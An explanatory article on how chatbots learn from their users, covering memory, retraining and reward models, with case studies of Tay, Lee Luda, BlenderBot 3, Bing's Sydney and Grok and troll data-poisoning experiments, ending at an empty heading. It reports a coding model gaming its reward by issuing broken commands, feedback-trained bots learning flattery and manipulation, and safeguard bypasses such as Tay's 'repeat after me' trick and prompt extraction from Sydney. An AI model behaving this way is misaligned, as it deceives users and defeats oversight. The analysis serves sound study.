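# How chatbots that learn from their users go wrong, and whether user attachment makes it worse

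## How chatbots learn from the people who talk to them

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Some chatbots do one job, such as changing a flight booking, and the conversation ends when the job is done. Open-ended chatbots have no fixed task and will talk about any subject for as long as the user likes. They include general assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and companion apps, which offer the chatbot as a friend, partner or character the user can have an ongoing relationship with.

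Chatbots were learning from their users before the current technology existed. Cleverbot, which went online in 2008, saves what people type and searches those conversations for something a person once said in reply to a similar line. Today's chatbots mostly run on large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next. A model stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts but ordinary conversation does not. Before each reply, the model reads its context, which consists of the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. A user can therefore affect the text the model reads or, through training, the weights themselves.

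### Four learning routes

User input changes a bot through the current conversation, through stored memory, through periodic retraining or through immediate updating.

A chatbot can imitate the current conversation without further training. A language model continues a text in keeping with what came before, so a user who writes sarcastically tends to get some sarcasm back, and an hour of praise for a business plan makes more praise likely. The effect can appear within a few messages, but it affects only that user and ends when they start a new chat. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 38 American college students each use one continuous chat for two weeks, then had several models answer requests for personal advice with and without that history. With the history, overly agreeable advice from Meta's Llama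 4 Scout rose by 25%, while OpenAI's GPT 5.1 showed no significant change, so the effect evidently varies a good deal by model.

Memory carries a user's influence into later conversations. The software writes and stores notes about the user, then puts the ones that seem relevant back into the context. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple version in a research chatbot that Meta put online that year. If a user confirmed that their cat was black, the model could write the note "I have a black cat" and retrieve it when it seemed relevant. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a similar list, which depended on strong cues such as a request to remember something. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company added a background process in April 2025 that goes through past chats and writes memories without being asked, and in 2026 it rebuilt the whole feature around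 that process. The feature now updates its notes, so that after a trip, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that the user went.

Such notes affect only one account. They take effect in the next conversation or once the background process has run, and the user can delete them. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat may leave behind a memory saved from it, so the user has to delete both. The option "Don't mention this again" makes a subject come up less often but does not delete anything. The summary that users can inspect does not list everything ChatGPT may draw on, and users cannot correct notes they don't know about.

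Periodic retraining changes the model's weights. The developer collects conversations and ratings, trains a new version of the model on some of them, tests it and releases it to everyone. BlenderBot 3 let users rate each message with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a thumbs-down opened a menu of complaints, such as rudeness or nonsense. Shuster and colleagues stated that the bot would learn from these conversations and ratings in large batches, and that nothing a user typed would change the model immediately.

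In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the privacy policies that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had in force in May 2025, and concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. Some let users opt out and some do not. A company may not have trained on every chat that its policy allows it to use.

Retraining is slow compared with memory. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, in roughly a year. Each update reaches every user of the model, including people who never rated anything. Only the developer can undo an update, by restoring an earlier version, which also removes any improvements the update made. OpenAI took around 24 hours to fully roll back an April 2025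 update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users.

With immediate updating, a chatbot's weights change while people are using it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, built software that does this for personal agents, chatbots that also carry out tasks on a user's devices. After each reply, a second model uses the user's next message to rate the reply several times as good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0), and the majority rating becomes the score. A complaint such as "you should have checked the file first" also provides a hint about what a better reply would have contained. Training runs in the background, and the live bot receives new weights at intervals. In tests with simulated users from different professions, the bot needed about ten sessions to adapt to each user's preferences. *Sleep-Time Training* (2026) describes a slower variant that turns a day's exchanges into new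 weights while the user is idle, tested so far on one synthetic user over four days.

Cursor, a company that sells a coding assistant, does something close to this with real customers. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company turns customers' responses into scores and can release a retrained version of its Composer model as often as every five hours, after automatic tests for anything that got worse. At first the system discarded any attempt in which the model issued a broken command. The model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded attempt could never count against it. Cursor fixed this by counting the broken commands as failures. Cursor's engineers can also use software to check whether code works. For a conversation about loneliness, the makers of a companion app would have to rely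 mostly on the user's reaction, which the bot is already learning to make favorable.

When a chatbot updates immediately, each update affects everyone who shares its weights. Composer's customers share one model, so each customer is affected by everyone else's reactions. Giving each user separate weights would confine the damage to that user, but other people's ratings could no longer help correct the bot. To undo a bad update, the developer has to work out when the trouble began and restore a copy saved before then. Deleting the offending messages does not help, because the weights have already changed.

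### How ratings become training

OpenAI says that to make ChatGPT, it starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of good replies. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, each response gets a rating, and the training adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated kinds of reply more likely and poorly rated kinds less likely.

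People cannot score every practice reply by hand, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which replies people prefer. Raters see two replies to the same prompt and pick one. From many such choices, the reward model learns to give each reply a score, and a wider gap between two scores means a more confident prediction. In the standard formula, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are the two scores. With a gap of two points, raters should prefer the higher-scoring reply about 88% of the time. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce replies with high scores. These scores may not match what raters actually like, and what raters like may not be good for the person reading.

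Ordinary users rarely compare two replies. They click thumbs up or thumbs down, send an emoji, complain, or keep chatting, and developers can treat any of these as a rating. Developers can use these ratings to build a reward model or to train the chatbot directly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots directly on thumbs up and thumbs down. They also explain that companies want users' ratings in addition to those of paid raters because users' ratings are free, track the satisfaction that keeps customers on the platform, and could help make a chatbot that fits each person better.

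The same paper gives four reasons for distrusting these ratings. People like to hear that they are right. They rate a reply straight away, while the harm from bad advice may take months to appear. They do not see everything the bot did, so a false statement that a booking went through can earn a thumbs-up. Some users also rate dishonestly to teach the bot bad behaviour, which is called data poisoning.

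Paid raters have most of these weaknesses too. But the model normally has no information about the paid rater who will judge it, while a user's messages may reveal a lot about the user who will rate the reply. This makes targeted feedback gaming possible, in which a chatbot learns to get good ratings by flattering, deceiving or manipulating the users on whom those tactics work.

OpenAI's score combines many signals, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight on each signal shapes how the chatbot behaves, so a thumbs-up signal that does little damage could do much more if its weight were increased.

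### Three harmful effects

*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) sorts the harmful behaviour of open-ended chatbots into three effects.

In the instigator effect, or Tay effect, the bot itself produces the harmful content. The second name comes from Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft shut down in March 2016 for producing offensive language. Whether content is harmful can depend on the audience. In one of the paper's examples, a bot read out a newspaper story about Santa Claus being dead, which is a problem only if a child is listening.

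In the yea-sayer effect, or ELIZA effect, a chatbot goes along with something harmful that the user has said. ELIZA was a 1960s program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that turned users' phrases back on them without understanding them. (Elsewhere, "ELIZA effect" usually means people's readiness to believe that a program understands them.) When a tester told Zo, another Microsoft chatbot, that women exaggerate their problems at work, it answered "Heck women" with a sad face. A filter that checks replies one at a time would struggle to catch such agreement, because a reply like "I agree with you!" seems harmless without the message before it. Researchers now mostly discuss this behavior as a form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests.

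The impostor effect occurs when a bot that the user takes to be competent gives unsafe advice in a dangerous situation. Dinan and colleagues cite an earlier study of voice assistants in which a participant told Apple's Siri about taking the opioid OxyContin for back pain and asked how many drinks would be all right that evening. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m. with the label "chronic back pain". The participant concluded that it was fine to drink until ten, a mistake the study's researchers rated as potentially fatal.

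Cleaner training data can reduce the Tay effect. It does less to stop a bot from agreeing with hateful remarks (the ELIZA effect) or giving bad advice in an emergency, because avoiding those mistakes requires the bot to recognise what is happening in the conversation. Training a bot to win users' approval seems most likely to worsen the ELIZA effect, since agreeing with people is the easiest way to please them. Dinan and colleagues anticipated this problem when they imagined a companion bot that always tells people what they most want to hear, and asked whether society should regulate it like a drug or leave the choice to its users.

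### Where attachment could come in

User vulnerability is how easily a given person comes to harm. If two people get the same bad advice from the same bot, and one laughs at it while the other acts on it, they differ in vulnerability. System susceptibility is how readily a bot produces harmful output under given conditions. Researchers can measure it by sending a bot the same request after different conversations, or after different training, and counting the harmful replies, whether or not anyone is hurt by them.

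Attachment is a strong emotional bond with a chatbot. It may well make users more vulnerable, since people take advice more readily from someone they are fond of. But it is distinct from both vulnerability and dependence, because a person can love a companion bot without being fragile or unable to do without it. Evidence that attached users suffer more does not establish whether attachment makes the bot itself behave worse, but attachment might do so in at least three ways.

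Attached users probably write more about private troubles, express more affection, ask for reassurance more often and have longer conversations. All of this enters the context, and some of it enters the memory, so a model that adjusts its answers to fit its context has more material to adjust to. Jain and colleagues found that memory profiles were associated with the largest increases in agreeable advice for three of their five models, up to 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But those profiles came from students who used a plain research chatbot in exchange for a gift card, and there is little reason to think that many of them grew attached to it.

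Attached users may also supply different training signals. Someone devoted to a character might reward warmth over accuracy and stay in a conversation that a stranger would have left. People who talk to a bot for hours every day also generate more data than casual users, so unless the developer corrects for this, retraining could make the bot follow their preferences with everyone. Williams and colleagues tested something similar with simulated users whose profiles imply that they are gullible or overdependent on a chatbot therapist. But the researchers programmed these users to reward harmful replies, so the experiment can show what a bot learns from such ratings, but not whether attached people give them. The researchers acknowledge that many real users might prefer a difficult truth.

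Users' attachment to a chatbot could also delay the repair of its faults. BlenderBot 3 had a safety classifier, a list of forbidden words and stock answers for topics such as self-harm, and users could report anything these missed. OpenAI was also monitoring user feedback, among other signals, when it recognised the problem with its April 2025 update within days. Attached users may not report a harmful reply if they forgive it or worry that a complaint will change a companion they love, and they may resist the correction when the developer makes one. This would keep the faulty version in service longer without making any single reply worse. Attachment could also speed up repairs, since a person who talks to a bot every day is well placed to notice when it changes.

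Different kinds of evidence can answer different parts of this question. A public incident proves that a released bot can behave a certain way, but rarely proves why, because outsiders see the output without the training behind it. Controlled experiments can establish causes because researchers change one thing and hold the rest constant. However, their users are often simulated, and Williams and colleagues used no real ones, citing cost and ethics. Companies hold the records that would resolve most of the argument, such as ratings, training runs, and usage before and after each change, and for the most part they publish only what they choose to. Chat logs and surveys can document how attached users and their bots treat each other. They are much weaker evidence of whether the attachment or the flattery came first, since either could as easily lead to the other. The people who volunteer their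 logs are also not a random sample. Lawsuits can force the disclosure of internal documents and sworn testimony, but a complaint is one side's account, and a settlement may end the case before any court decides what the bot did or whether it caused the harm.

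## Public failures from Tay to Grok, and what caused each

Between 2016 and 2025, five chatbots became notorious for things they told the public: Microsoft's Tay, the South Korean bot Lee Luda, Meta's BlenderBot 3, Microsoft's Bing chat and xAI's Grok. People often explain all five by saying that the bot learned from its users, too many of whom were vile. This is true of a given bot only if users' messages changed it in a way that outlasted their own conversations and made its replies to other people worse. A bot that tweets a slur because someone told it to repeat one is faulty, but it hasn't learned anything. If a bot was already hateful at launch, the cause is the data its developer chose.

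### Tay

Microsoft released Tay on March 23, 2016, on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. Its persona was a 19-year-old American girl, and its behaviour drew on young adults' online chatter and material from improvisational comedians. Kati London, who led its development, told BuzzFeed News at the launch that Tay was really entertainment and had "positions on things". The reporter, who had tried the bot for a week, asked it whether it would kill the infant Hitler, and it answered "Of course". London also said that Tay got smarter the more people talked to it, and when the reporter asked how, she called that part of the "special sauce".

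Microsoft has never published a full account of Tay's design. The best clues come from Xiaoice, an older Microsoft chatbot in China whose technology Tay shared. According to *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016), both bots could store conversations, search them for exchanges like the current one and rank the possible answers. Such a bot can learn quickly without any change to a model's weights, because as soon as the software adds a user's line to the collection, the bot can use it as a reply to somebody else, much like Cleverbot. Most of the disagreement about Tay is over whether its software was adding the public's tweets to its collection while the bot was live, which nobody outside Microsoft knows.

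Users of 4chan and 8chan, message boards known for pranks and extremist posts, treated Tay as a game from the start. A thread about it opened on 4chan's politics board at about 11 a.m. on launch day, and for hours people provoked the bot and got mostly jokes out of it. Shortly before 5 p.m., someone noticed that Tay would tweet whatever followed the words "repeat after me", and another user posted instructions within minutes.

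BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reproduced one user's attempts to get an anti-Semitic remark from Tay. Tay first replied that it was not one to comment on such issues. The user then got the remark by starting the "repeat after me" game, which bypassed whatever had protected Tay from the question. Alex Kantrowitz, the reporter on that story, told NPR the same week, in WRVO's *Internet Trolls Turn A Computer Into A Nazi* (2016), that Microsoft had programmed the game deliberately. The two reports amount to one source, and Microsoft has not confirmed that the game was deliberate. The command could also have been a testing tool that the developers forgot to remove, or a habit that the bot had picked up from its data.

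Users also exploited a feature that circled a face in a photo and put a message over it. They sent Tay photos of Hitler, and one came back with the words "swag alert". Smerity notes in *TayAndYou* that the feature had only a few captions to choose from. Tay did not need to learn anything about Hitler to produce that picture, since it would have captioned any face the same way.

Tay tweeted that Hitler had been right and that it hated Jews, and it recited a white supremacist slogan at a user's request. It also abused Zoe Quinn, a game developer and a main target of Gamergate, an online harassment campaign. Microsoft had anticipated some subjects, giving Tay a stock reply condemning Gamergate and safe, canned answers about Eric Garner, whom New York police had killed in 2014. But this protection evidently did not extend to Quinn.

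Microsoft took Tay offline after about 16 hours. Neff and Nagy estimate that it posted about 93,000 tweets, and Smerity more than 96,000. That is close to a hundred a minute, far too many for any staff to read. A week later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing. It tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck repeating one sentence, and Microsoft took it offline again.

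Microsoft's explanation changed over the first two days. On March 24 it told reporters that "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (quoted in Ingram, 2016). A second statement that day described a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", which sounds more like misuse of a feature than like learning. On March 25 Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He wrote that a coordinated attack by a subset of people had exploited a vulnerability, which he did not identify. He said the company had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested the bot, but had made a critical oversight about this attack, for which it took full responsibility. He also wrote that AI systems feed off both good and bad interactions with people, but did not say how much of that had happened in Tay's 16 hours.

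### How much of it did Tay learn?

The Verge, in a report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest copied users who had told it to "repeat after me". But some did not. During an unremarkable conversation, one user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that he "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". When another user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up.

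Many later accounts treat such replies as proof that Tay was learning. One retrospective, also in the AI Incident Database, cites the Gervais tweet as a case of Tay absorbing the trolls' language and repeating it unprompted. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, classifies the incident as data poisoning. According to PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry, *Tay Poisoning*, the attackers used the "repeat after me" function to skew Tay's dataset towards racist language, which the bot then used with innocent users.

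The Gervais tweet is weak evidence that trolls taught Tay what to say. Nobody has produced an earlier message in which a troll taught it that sentence or anything like it. The tweet reads like a program joining words that often appear near each other online, and people had often argued online about Hitler and atheism before March 2016. Tay also had an answer about killing Hitler in the week before its release, before the 4chan users had found it.

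Smerity goes further and argues that Tay was toxic before it had any contact with the public. One of its wittier replies copied a month-old tweet word for word, and Smerity says that many of the replies most noticed for cleverness or offensiveness were almost exact repeats of old posts. On this account, the developers had trained Tay on unfiltered text from the internet, and the bot may not have learned from its conversations at all. Smerity had no access to the training data either, though, and a few matches cannot establish where most of the offensive tweets came from. The theory also seems to conflict with London's claim that Tay improved as people talked to it, unless she meant that Microsoft would use the conversations in later versions.

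Microsoft could probably tell from its logs whether Tay learned from the attack or only repeated what users told it to say. It could take every hateful reply to a harmless question and look for the same wording in users' earlier messages and in the data from before the launch. It could also check whether such replies became more common as the day went on, as they should have if Tay was learning from the attack. If Tay was only repeating users, hateful replies would have gone only to people who asked for them. Outsiders can't run either check because Microsoft deleted the offensive tweets, and the surviving screenshots often leave out the preceding message, which pranksters had good reason to crop.

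The belief that the public corrupted Tay spread before anyone had looked into it. Neff and Nagy collected 1,000 tweets about the bot, each from a different user, and found two main themes. Some people saw Tay as an innocent victim whose behavior reflected society, while others saw it as a threat and brought up Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. The study is sometimes useful as a history of Tay, but it is about what people thought of the bot, and Neff and Nagy write that they did not set out to explain how it worked.

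So in many of the worst tweets, Tay was repeating what users told it to say, and bad training data may explain some of the others. Tay may also have learned from users while it was running, but no public evidence shows that it did. Even if it did, Microsoft had still chosen a network with a well-known harassment problem for a bot that anyone could command.

### Xiaoice, the bot that did not fail

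Tay's design alone does not seem to explain its failure, since Xiaoice, a similar Microsoft chatbot, did not fail the same way. Microsoft launched Xiaoice in China in 2014, and by Lee's account some 40 million people were using it when Tay went wrong. Neff and Nagy give a lower figure of 20 million registered users and report more than 10 billion conversations. According to BuzzFeed News, Microsoft had released similar bots in China and Japan and had seen nothing like Tay's collapse.

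Censorship is the most popular explanation for why Xiaoice didn't go wrong the way Tay did. An essay from Santa Clara University quotes the technology journalist Peter Bright, who suggested that Chinese controls on speech may have protected the bot. He argued that nobody could have taught Xiaoice about the Tiananmen Square massacre because the messages would have disappeared, and that users held back for fear of losing their accounts. Neff and Nagy point to the platforms. The Chinese networks were less public than Twitter, where everyone could instantly see an offensive reply and a prankster could win an audience with it. Xiaoice also had well over a year to develop before Tay existed, while Tay faced an organised raid on its first day.

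All of these probably helped, but they occurred together, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each contributed. What counts as a failure also differs between the two countries. In 2017 the Chinese company Tencent removed a version of Xiaoice from its messaging service after the bot told users that its China dream was to go to America, a reply few Americans would have complained about.

Xiaoice's users were also much more attached to it than Tay's were. They turned to it after a breakup or the loss of a job, and often told it "I love you". The comparison suggests that attached users are less likely to cause a scandal like Tay's, since people who love a chatbot have little wish to humiliate it in public. It is very weak evidence that they make a chatbot safer overall, because if Xiaoice flattered them or gave them bad advice in private, no newspaper would have found out.

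### Lee Luda

Scatter Lab, a South Korean company, released the chatbot Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger in late December 2020. It had the persona of a 20-year-old female university student and talked like a close friend. More than 750,000 people used it in about three weeks.

Luda's fluency came from people's private messages. Scatter Lab also ran Science of Love, a dating-advice app whose customers uploaded their chats from KakaoTalk, Korea's main messaging service, to find out how much affection the other person felt. South Korea's privacy regulator later found that the company had trained Luda on about 9.4 billion of these messages, from some 600,000 people. To reply, the software picked from about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties, so many of Luda's lines were ones a real woman had once typed to somebody she knew.

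Some users set out to abuse Luda. On one male-dominated forum, people traded advice on getting around its keyword filters to have sexual conversations with it. Others asked for its views on minorities, and it replied that it hated lesbians and made disparaging remarks about disabled people. Users also reported that Luda produced what looked like strangers' names, addresses and bank details.

Scatter Lab suspended Luda in January 2021 and apologised for its discriminatory remarks, which it said did not reflect the company's thinking. It described Luda as a childlike AI that had only just begun to talk to people and still had much to learn. This description suggests that users had taught Luda the remarks, but the company's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, had explained a few days earlier that Luda did not learn directly from its conversations with users. Scatter Lab intended to have human labellers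 first go through the hostile conversations and mark what was wrong with them, so that a later version could learn to respond better.

Luda's harmful output came from training completed before its public release. People had given their messages to a different product, for a different purpose, without knowing that a chatbot would one day repeat them. People are less guarded with a partner than with strangers, so private messages contain prejudices and personal details that their writers would not post on Twitter. Luda's users had not supplied this material, though they could draw out the worst of it by asking leading questions.

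In April 2021 the regulator fined Scatter Lab about 103 million won, then roughly $93,000, for using the messages without proper consent. The other people in the uploaded chats had never been customers of the dating app. Of the five cases, Luda is probably the clearest example of a bot going wrong because it learned from people's messages, and it has almost nothing in common with the usual story about Tay.

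### BlenderBot 3

Meta put BlenderBot 3 online for adults in the United States on August 5, 2022. The bot kept notes about its users and could search the internet. Before starting, users had to acknowledge that it might make untrue or offensive statements and agree not to provoke such statements on purpose.

Reporters and other curious people started testing it at once, often by asking about Meta. The bot called Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, creepy and manipulative. It told a *Wall Street Journal* reporter that Donald Trump was still president, and in another conversation it entertained the idea that Jewish people control the economy.

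These replies appeared within days of the launch, and several commentators compared the bot to Tay. Meta retrained BlenderBot 3 only in batches, so the first public users were talking to the model exactly as Meta had released it. Their conversations could not yet have changed its weights, which rules out the most obvious parallel with Tay.

The remaining possible causes are the text on which Meta originally trained the model, the web pages it found during a conversation, and the conversation itself. The remarks about Zuckerberg could easily have come from the web, where many articles criticise him. A user who hints at a conspiracy theory also makes any language model more likely to continue in the same vein. Screenshots of single replies rarely show enough of the conversation to distinguish between these causes.

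Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, responded on August 8. She called the offensive replies painful to see but defended public demonstrations as necessary for finding and fixing such problems. She did not blame the users. She also published how often users had flagged the bot's messages, which was unusual for these incidents. A quarter of participants had given feedback, on 260,000 messages in total. They flagged 0.11% of these, fewer than 300, as inappropriate and 1.36% as nonsensical.

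Both numbers are imperfect measurements. People trying to provoke the bot would have pushed the rate up, while people who agreed with a bigoted reply, or found it funny, had no reason to flag it. Still, anyone who read only the headlines might have guessed that the bot was offensive most of the time.

### Bing's Sydney

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and opened it to a limited group of testers. The chatbot ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, a large language model, and could read web pages before it answered. Microsoft's internal code name for it was Sydney, and testers soon got it to reveal that name and its confidential instructions.

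In the most famous conversation, which lasted over two hours, *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose asked the bot about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the parts of ourselves that we hide. It said it wanted to be free of its rules, told Roose it loved him and insisted that he was unhappy in his marriage. When he changed the subject, it went back to declaring its love. Roose acknowledged that he had pushed it out of its comfort zone.

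On February 15, Microsoft wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its intended tone. The company suggested that a very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected users' tone. Two days later, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day, noting that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

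In this case the chatbot learned from the current conversation, so one strange answer made others more likely until the tester started a new chat. Microsoft never suggested that one tester's conversation had changed the model for other testers, which makes this case very different from the popular idea of a chatbot spoiled by the public. Later experiments have measured persona drift, a model's gradual movement away from its trained character, under much better conditions than a newspaper interview allows.

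Conversation length cannot be the whole explanation, however. In one widely shared exchange, a user asked for showings of the new *Avatar* film. Bing insisted that the year was still 2022 and, within a handful of messages, accused him of not having been a good user. Another tester, the student Marvin von Hagen, had posted the bot's hidden instructions on Twitter. When he asked what it knew about him, it searched the web, found the posts and told him he was a threat to its security. The search had put a public argument about the bot into its context, so he did not need a long conversation to get a hostile reply. In November 2022, months before the launch, a user in an early test in India complained on a Microsoft forum that a chatbot called Sydney was being rude.

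The chatbot was combative from early on, and long conversations seem to have brought out more of that behavior. The cap may well have helped. Reports of the chatbot declaring love became much rarer afterwards, but Microsoft was adjusting other parts of the system at the same time, so outsiders cannot attribute the drop to the cap alone.

Some users angrily complained that the limit had lobotomised Sydney. Microsoft raised it slightly within days, citing requests for longer chats. In 2016, people who suspected the company of editing Tay's tweets had similarly campaigned under the hashtag #JusticeForTay. Both episodes fit the idea that users may resist the repair of a bot they like, but neither group had more than a few days to become attached. Some of Tay's defenders presumably just enjoyed the offensive tweets, and many of Sydney's wanted a more entertaining product.

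### Grok

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Users of the social network X can tag its account in a thread, and it reads the posts and answers publicly. That makes it the later bot most like Tay, though its model is far more capable.

On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic tropes and called itself "MechaHitler". In the most notorious thread, users asked it about an account that seemed to celebrate the deaths of children in floods in Texas. Grok drew attention to the account holder's Jewish-sounding surname. When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler. Other users then competed to get similar replies. Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been too compliant to user prompts and too eager to please.

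On July 12, xAI apologised and published the most specific explanation that any of the four developers has given. Late on July 7, it had changed software that prepares Grok's instructions. The company said the change was active for 16 hours and was unrelated to the underlying language model. The change restored old instructions, including ones telling Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reply like a human and keep things engaging, and to understand a post's tone, context and language and "Reflect that in your response."

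To find which instructions caused the problem, xAI removed lines one at a time and observed the effect. It concluded that the instructions had made Grok put engaging the user above its own values and follow earlier posts in a thread even when they were hateful. The company deleted the old code and published new instructions.

This is much better evidence than an apology alone, because xAI changed one thing at a time, which only xAI could do. But it did not publish the results, so readers have to take its word for how much each line mattered. Following the thread also cannot explain everything, because Grok had to learn in training what an antisemitic joke about surnames is before it could make one. In the days before the incident, xAI had also openly instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them, a line that xAI removed on July 8. A reader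 could reasonably suspect that xAI wanted Grok to be provocative, and that Grok became more provocative than xAI had planned.

Users influenced Grok only through the posts it was reading at the time, which xAI had instructed it to imitate. A hateful thread produced hateful replies, which became part of the thread and influenced Grok's reply to the next person who tagged it. Removing a few lines of instructions fixed the problem, which would not have worked if the public had been retraining the model.

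### Whether users corrupted these bots

In all five incidents, what people typed affected what the bot said, and some of Tay's and Grok's users were plainly trying to produce the worst replies they could. But almost any chatbot responds to its user's last message. Saying that users corrupted a bot implies that the bot itself became worse, which is harder to support. BlenderBot 3 and Luda were designed so that they could not learn live from the public. Sydney and Grok went wrong because of text they were reading at the time, and neither company reported any lasting change to the model. Only Tay may have learned from its attackers during the attack, and that remains unproven.

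The right fix depends on the cause. If hostile users had retrained a bot, the developer would need to identify their messages and keep them out of the training data, and researchers have since tested methods for ignoring such users. Filtering would not have helped Luda, whose data came from ordinary people talking to their partners, or Grok, whose developers had to remove their own instructions. Blaming users also suits a company, because a phrase like "coordinated attack" makes Microsoft sound like the victim rather than the maker of a bot that would tweet anything on command.

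These incidents don't show how often chatbots fail. They became famous because the replies were shocking, public and easy to screenshot. People went looking for such replies, while millions of dull ones went unrecorded. Nobody has published the share of Tay's tweets that were offensive, so readers cannot tell whether it was one in ten or one in a thousand. Publicity also depends on how widely a bot is used. A bot that sends ten million messages a day, with one in a million shocking, will still produce ten shocking replies daily, while a much worse bot with a thousand users may never make the news.

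This selection of cases also overrepresents one kind of harm. All five bots became notorious mainly for the Tay effect, in which the bot itself produces the offensive content. A bot that agrees with its user is much less likely to cause an outcry, because the user is usually pleased. If a companion app spent months assuring a lonely user that his family was against him, he would probably not post the conversation to complain.

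These public failures are poor evidence on whether user attachment makes chatbots behave worse, because nobody compared attached users with anyone else. Pranksters, reporters and strangers got these bots to behave badly, often within minutes, so a deep emotional bond is clearly not necessary for bad behaviour.

The table gives the developer's explanation for each incident beside the cause that the public evidence best supports.

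| Incident | Developer's explanation | Best-supported cause | Did the public retrain the bot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, March 2016 | Coordinated attack on a vulnerability | "Repeat after me" and weak filters, perhaps with toxic training data | Possibly; unproven |
| Lee Luda, December 2020 to January 2021 | An immature bot with much to learn | Private messages that Scatter Lab used for training and replies | No; the messages came from another app |
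| BlenderBot 3, August 2022 | A known risk of public research | Original training data, web pages and leading questions | No; Meta retrained in batches |
| Bing's Sydney, February 2023 | Long sessions and mirroring of users' tone | A combative persona that long or hostile contexts made worse | No sign of it |
| Grok, July 2025 | Old instructions that made it follow users' posts | Those instructions, acting on hateful threads | No sign of it |

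## Experiments with users who try to teach a bot bad behaviour

Nobody outside Microsoft can tell how much Tay learned from its attackers. In an experiment, researchers can decide which users are hostile and what they send, retrain a system on the resulting data, and measure how much worse it becomes for everyone else. They have tried this with false labels, abusive conversations and dishonest ratings.

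### Helpers and trolls

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment of this kind, in which researchers at Meta trained a safety classifier, a small program that sorts chat messages into safe and unsafe. They did not train a chatbot on the trolls' data. Developers can use a safety classifier to choose which conversations a chatbot learns from or to block its replies, so a corrupted classifier would leave a bot less protected.

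The researchers began with messages that paid workers had written and labelled, and gave about ten to each imaginary user. Half the users were "helpers", who labelled everything correctly. The other half were "trolls", and the standard troll gave the wrong label 80% of the time. Each training set had only 200 messages, because more data would have made the task too easy.

To find the bad labels, the researchers trained a classifier on part of the data and had it predict the labels in the rest. The simplest method discarded any message where the prediction and the user's label disagreed. But a disagreement may only mean that the message is hard to judge, or that the classifier learned from trolls' labels. A user's whole record is better evidence. Anyone can choose one odd label, but someone who disagrees with the classifier eight times out of ten is probably a troll. The most successful method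 discarded everything from users with too many disagreements, then discarded suspicious messages from the remaining users.

The table shows the finished classifier's error rate on clean test messages. With helpers only, it was 4%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

| Type of troll | What the trolls do | No detection | Judging each message | Judging messages and users | Perfect detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
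| Standard | Usually reverse the correct label | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Master | Do the same with messages that are hard to judge | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Lazy | Often label at random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Safe | Label everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe | Label everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Gaslight | Send only subtle unsafe messages and label them safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

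With standard trolls, the best method found 83% of the bad examples, but 46% of what it discarded was good data. The error rate still fell sharply, so keeping the bad labels raised errors more than losing the good ones did. With no trolls, the method raised the error rate only from 4% to 5%. Discarding all messages from suspicious users worked less well (a 23% error rate with standard trolls), because most trolls label some messages correctly.

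No method beat plain training against gaslight trolls, and most did worse. Ju and colleagues suggest this is partly because the classifier never saw such subtle messages with the right label. This gap is worrying because, as they also point out, ordinary chat logs resemble this case. People don't label their own insults as unsafe, so a developer who trains on the logs in effect treats every message as safe.

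The researchers also examined conversations from the public release of BlenderBot 3. Paid workers judged 31% of the public's messages to be poor and 42% of those, about 13% of all messages, to be rude or inappropriate. The main experiments, in which half of all users were trolls, therefore had a much worse mix of users than the public release. On a sample of 527 messages, considering the user's other messages again identified bad messages more accurately than judging each message alone.

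### Retraining on hostile conversations

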